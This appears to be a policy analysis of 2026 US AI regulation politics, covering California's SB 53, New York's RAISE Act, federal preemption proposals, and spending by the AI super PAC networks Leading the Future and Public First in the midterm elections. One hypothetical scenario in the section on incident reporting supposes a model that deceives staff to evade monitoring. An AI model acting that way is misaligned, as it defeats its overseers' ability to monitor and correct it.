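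If a moratorium on state laws comes first and Congress then fails to agree on federal rules, there are no rules. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, prefers the model of the Clean Air Act, under which states may go beyond a federal minimum. But the act also bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, except for California and states that copy its standards. Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that an AI model sold nationwide is more like a car than a local power plant.

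State laws have also served as models for Congress. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53. Caleb Knapp argues in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the leading states are creating a de facto national standard. Knapp's employer, the Alliance for Secure AI, lobbies for state and federal safety laws. Knapp also writes that more than 250 state lawmakers opposed federal efforts to override their AI laws.

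Some conservatives also oppose overriding state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress in June 2025 to drop the moratorium. Republican-led states have AI laws that could be overridden too. Bullock concluded that the June draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have overridden Idaho's law on chatbots.

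Child safety groups on the right have been more willing to bargain. Janet Vestal Kelly, who runs the Alliance for a Better Future, called the White House framework "an excellent start" but wanted it to include stronger protections for children. Many child safety advocates complained that it placed the duty of care on parents rather than technology companies. Leamer told the Daily Signal that stronger protections for children were the only way to win this coalition's support for preemption, and called them both good policy and "smart politics". These groups may care more about what the law says than about whether it is federal or state.

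### How the claims hold up

A company can obey both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. It could publish one safety framework detailed enough for New York and report incidents by New York's shorter deadline. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says California and New York would "have largely converged" once the amendments passed. Illinois has since enacted a law with substantially identical transparency rules, though it added outside audits.

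The campaign is right that states can diverge. If Hochul had signed the original bill, New York could have blocked the release of a model that California allowed. But New York's law, the campaign's main example of a patchwork, is now nearly a copy of California's.

The complaint that California dictates rules to the whole country is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If companies follow the strictest state's rules nationwide, they have one set of rules in practice. Opponents of state laws can still object that the wrong legislature wrote those rules, which is a serious point about democracy but not evidence that companies face 50 incompatible regimes.

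The small-firm argument fits these two laws badly. Bores told NPR that the RAISE Act would cover "maybe five companies, maybe seven companies", and the amended text exempts smaller developers from most of its requirements. A start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model appears to fall outside both laws, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, computing power above the threshold. More firms may cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, and California has told its technology department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

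Day (2025), in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, nevertheless used SB 53 to warn of disproportionate burdens on start-ups. That warning is more plausible for future state laws, or for laws on the use of AI, which can apply to any employer or shop that buys a chatbot.

There is little evidence about how much state AI laws cost businesses. ACT conceded in 2025 that "the full financial impact of this multi-state approach to AI regulation remains unclear". Crenshaw cites more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced that year, but most bills never become law, and only enacted laws impose compliance costs. SB 53 has been in effect for eleven months and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so nobody could have measured their combined effect.

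The available evidence suggests that SB 53 costs the companies it covers little. Major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the findings in both laws. They may also include the required report in a document they publish anyway. Since xAI can satisfy the law with a cursory document, compliance is unlikely to cost much. The top fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

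There is even less direct evidence for the China argument. Anthropic announced Mythos three months after SB 53 took effect, so the law did not stop American companies from advancing, but one example cannot show whether they would have moved faster without it. According to a commentary on the New York State Senate's website, China regulates AI more heavily at the national level than the United States does and has still been catching up. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulation itself makes the United States lose the race, but a weaker answer to the campaign's complaint about fragmentation, since China's rules are national.

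### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that one of its models has deceived staff to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is hurt, and the deception did not happen during a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both treat this as a critical safety incident.

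| Rules in force | Who must receive a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | March 16 |
| RAISE Act | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on March 4 |
| Moratorium with no federal rules | Nobody, under any AI safety law | None |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | The federal government | 9 a.m. on March 4, if the incident meets the bill's definition |

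Under a moratorium, the company could still choose to warn the authorities, and general laws might require some disclosure, such as to investors. But neither state could enforce its reporting deadline. The federal government's program for testing frontier models would not replace those deadlines, because it is voluntary. The White House finished the framework for that program in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

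The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would bring back a legal duty to report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, says the bill sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and that three of its four definitions of an incident require no actual harm. Under the bill's original preemption clause, the company would send one report, to Washington. The version Trahan proposed in November would make the federal rules a minimum and keep the state duties in force.

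Even then, the company might not have to prepare three separate reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let state officials accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, though New York would still require a copy of the federal report. If officials in both states agreed, Congress could give companies almost all the uniformity they want on incident reporting without overriding either law.

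One weakness of the state laws is that neither treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, as a critical safety incident unless it results in death or bodily injury. The original RAISE Act would have required a report within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, according to Newsio.

### What the group's federal standard would contain

Preemption could leave the public with more or less protection, depending on the federal rules that come with it, and Build American AI has said little about those rules. When Transformer searched the group's website in spring 2026, it found regulation mentioned only once outside the privacy policy, in a template letter to legislators that said "let's clear away unnecessary regulations".

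Leamer went somewhat further in April, telling the Daily Signal that the White House framework had "the realism and pragmatic approach we've been pushing for". The group has thus endorsed an outline, which says that AI services children are likely to use should have features that reduce sexual exploitation and the encouragement of self-harm. It also says that households should not pay higher electricity bills because of data centers, and that Congress should help agencies fight AI-enabled scams. Leamer called the framework "kind of open-ended" and considered that an advantage because it left room for conservatives' demands.

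That endorsement weakens Transformer's finding but doesn't refute it. In those remarks, Leamer did not say which duties a frontier developer should have, how quickly it should report an accident, or who should check its safety claims. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set duties and reporting deadlines, and Illinois has begun to establish who checks safety claims.

The FRONTIER Act gives Build American AI a detailed bill to support or oppose. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the group supported the preemption clause but opposed the audits and reporting duties, it would be asking for something close to a moratorium on frontier safety laws. Supporting the whole bill as introduced would mean asking for federal rules stricter in several respects than the California law they would replace.

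## The group's critics and the money spent on the other side

A person can want one federal AI law and still object to how Build American AI and its allied super PACs campaign for it. Watchdog groups complain that a few donors supply most of the money and that voters can't find out enough about how the network spends it. The same complaint would apply to a network with the opposite policy, and Public First, which is on the other side, is about as secretive.

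### Concentrated and undisclosed money

In its September 2026 case study, Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. It argues that such spending can determine who can mount a serious campaign, and that officeholders then put donors' wishes ahead of the public's. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. The poll was about data centers, however, and most people have probably never considered whether federal law should override a state's AI rules. The organization wants stricter disclosure rules. It lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as donors, although OpenAI denies giving to the network.

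Campaign Legal Center has also challenged how the network reports its spending. On May 5, 2026, it filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, the network's Republican and Democratic super PACs. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to a Delaware corporation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. According to The Intercept's figures, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million by late October, and Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants $21.3 million.

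Super PACs must disclose whom they pay. The complaint alleges that the two corporations pass the money on to consultants, pollsters and ad makers whose names never appear in the filings. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC has too few commissioners to act on the complaint.

The most direct criticism of Build American AI is about its social media advertising. In the spring of 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video with the group's message about China. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reproduces parts of the article. One sample script included a warning that China might get "personal data from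 me and my kids". Two influencers who post about family life labeled their videos as advertisements but did not name Build American AI, so viewers could not tell that the sponsor was tied to AI investors.

The public record does not fully support the headline of that press release. FEC filings show gifts from OpenAI's president and from a company owned by a Palantir co-founder, not from OpenAI or Palantir themselves.

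The network's election ads can be just as hard to connect with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" in an ad that never explicitly mentioned AI.

### The model from the crypto industry

Public Citizen, another watchdog, calls committees of this kind "corporate supremacist" super PACs. Through them, an industry builds up a very large fund to punish candidates who want to regulate it and help friendly candidates in both parties. Sledge explained that the model is the crypto super PAC Fairshake.

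Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost that year, Fairshake took credit almost immediately. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

The super PAC Fairshake had a counterpart in Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto signs up supporters and grades politicians on their attitude to crypto. Fairshake gave politicians a reason to fear the industry, and Stand With Crypto's list of supporters let the industry argue that ordinary voters wanted the same things it did.

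Leading the Future copied both parts of the crypto campaign, with a plan to score legislators and, through Build American AI, a supporter list of its own. The AI version starts at a disadvantage because a crypto law can change the value of what crypto owners hold, while chatbot users have no comparable stake in whether California or Congress regulates the company that made the chatbot.

### The network's reply and the rise of Public First

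Leading the Future's leaders say their spending is a response to powerful opponents. In 2025 they told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that "a vast force" wanted to slow down AI. That October they told Axios they would "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

Public First did not exist when Leading the Future launched, but wealthy donors were already funding AI safety advocacy. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues that Anthropic's support for state AI laws provoked the industry into forming its super PAC. The argument that the network's opponents also have wealthy backers has become more convincing as Public First has grown, but it doesn't address who finances Build American AI or who makes the super PACs' ads.

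Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First. The network consists of a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC works on Democratic races, Defending Our Values works on Republican ones, and the third, also called Public First, is bipartisan.

Public First wants stronger safeguards on AI and has fought attempts at federal preemption, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach. The two networks therefore disagree mainly about what a federal law must contain before it displaces state law.

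Public First Action said on June 30, 2026, that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given $20 million of that in February, and it gave another $20 million in July.

Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". That condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign ads but does much less to limit the network's election spending, because Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections if Anthropic pays for the educational work. A larger education budget may also raise the legal limit on election spending. Electioneering cannot be the primary activity of a 501(c)(4), and many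 lawyers take this to mean that it must stay below half of total spending.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend the money for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

### The same tests for both networks

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
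|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Money its super PACs raised | About $76 million | About $9 million by July 2026 |
| Donors to its nonprofit | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, apart from Anthropic, which announced its own gifts |
| Known backers' business interest | Investments and jobs in AI companies | Anthropic sells AI models |

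Public First discloses less about the sources of its election money than Leading the Future does. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* reported that Public First's super PACs had raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million on elections. The nonprofit probably supplied most of the difference, since it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter alone. If so, donors whom voters cannot identify paid for about half of Public First's election spending up to that point. Leading the Future's super PACs have raised almost all their money from named donors, though the firms that make their ads are hard to identify.

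Neither nonprofit publishes a list of its donors. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are public only because the company chose to announce them. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI and Google have also given to the group, but outsiders can't tell how much.

Donors on both sides could profit from the policies they support. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and would benefit from fewer rules on AI companies. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it asks for, which include independent evaluations and government power to block dangerous models, but a company that already employs a large safety staff can comply more cheaply than a smaller competitor. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing for customers and planning to sell shares to the public, according to an NPR story carried by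 WYSU (2026).

Some AI political money is spent outside both networks. Meta, which owns Facebook, funds separate super PACs that focus on state elections. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC backed by technology workers, supports stricter AI rules and campaigns against the influence of AI billionaires.

### The race for New York's 12th district

The two networks fought their most expensive contest in Manhattan, where Alex Bores ran in the Democratic primary of June 23, 2026, for an open House seat. Leading the Future had made him its main target, largely because he had pushed for a tougher RAISE Act than the one that became law.

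Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The Intercept's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies that Public First spent less, about $13 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the support at $19 million, which includes spending by other pro-safety super PACs.

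Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Supporters of AI regulation treated the narrow defeat as a partial success. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. In his concession, Bores said that the "AI oligarchs" had tried to make people afraid to stand up to them and had failed. Asked about the result, Vlasto said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the network would keep backing candidates who favor a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

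Calvin's account is plausible but hard to verify. The attacks made Bores better known, but Public First was spending even more to promote him at the same time, and nobody can separate the two effects. Leading the Future cannot safely take credit for his defeat either, because Lasher was the expected winner and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they can expect to become targets if they lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. Deterring them could matter more than one seat in Congress, but it would be hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record of the decision. At least one legislator was not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency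 bill, won a state Senate race on the same day as the New York primary.

### How much the networks spent

Published totals for AI spending in 2026 differ widely, mostly because they cover different groups and dates. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives a figure of just over $29 million. That is close to what Leading the Future's network spent in support of candidates, so it probably leaves out the money spent against Bores.

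| Count | Period | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | To the end of June | Both networks, 40 candidates | At least $44 million |
| Sledge | The primaries | Both networks | $50.7 million |
| Rouhandeh | To late October | Pro-AI groups | Over $29 million |
| Sataua | To early November | All AI super PACs, 68 seats | $79 million |
| Citation Needed | To early December | Leading the Future's network, 50 races | $37.6 million |

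Even the figures for a single candidate can differ, depending on what they count. The Texas Tribune, citing a firm that tracks airtime, reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 to air its Gober ad. Transformer put the committee's total spending for Gober at $747,550.

The networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million.

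Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". In a poll Guardrails Alliance commissioned in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters of likely voters said they were less inclined to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. But the group wanted that answer, and people often tell pollsters that outside money will change their vote when it won't. Part of the spending pattern also has a less embarrassing explanation. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, so a network that wants allies in both parties has good reason to spend early.

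### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026, and pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The results below come from Sataua and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White's newsletter, Citation Needed, is critical of both the crypto and AI industries.

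| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | None reported | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
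| Colorado, 8th district | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The AI industry spent more supporting Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who used that support as an attack line, calling Graham "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

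Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". They were bad for Leading the Future, but Republicans backed by Public First also lost in Florida and Alabama. The Democrats' strong year explains much of the pattern for both networks. The results are therefore better evidence that AI money could not save Republican candidates than that voters were choosing between two AI policies.

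According to WIRED, as cited by Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. The network's $37.6 million total for the whole election is unlikely to change much, because super PACs must report spending for or against candidates within a day or two as an election approaches. That total excludes whatever Build American AI spent on issue ads.

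### Why a high win rate says little about influence

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. That is a 96% success rate in the decided races, but if each of those 26 candidates had started with a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would have won without any help.

Some of the network's early choices were safe. Gober and another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, each won more than half the vote in March and so avoided a runoff. Transformer concluded that their races had never been close. Public First backed candidates in tighter contests that month, including three in Texas who went to runoffs. By July, though, it could also claim that every candidate it supported except Bores had won.

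Fairshake's win rate depended heavily on its choice of races. It claimed 86 wins in 93 races in 2026, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates.

Money given to a candidate who is certain to win can still buy influence. A new member of Congress may feel grateful, or may want the same help in two years and fear that it will go to an opponent instead. Detecting this influence requires comparing the votes on federal preemption of members who received the money with those of similar members who did not. Congress has not held a floor vote on a federal AI standard since Leading the Future began spending, so nobody can yet make the comparison.
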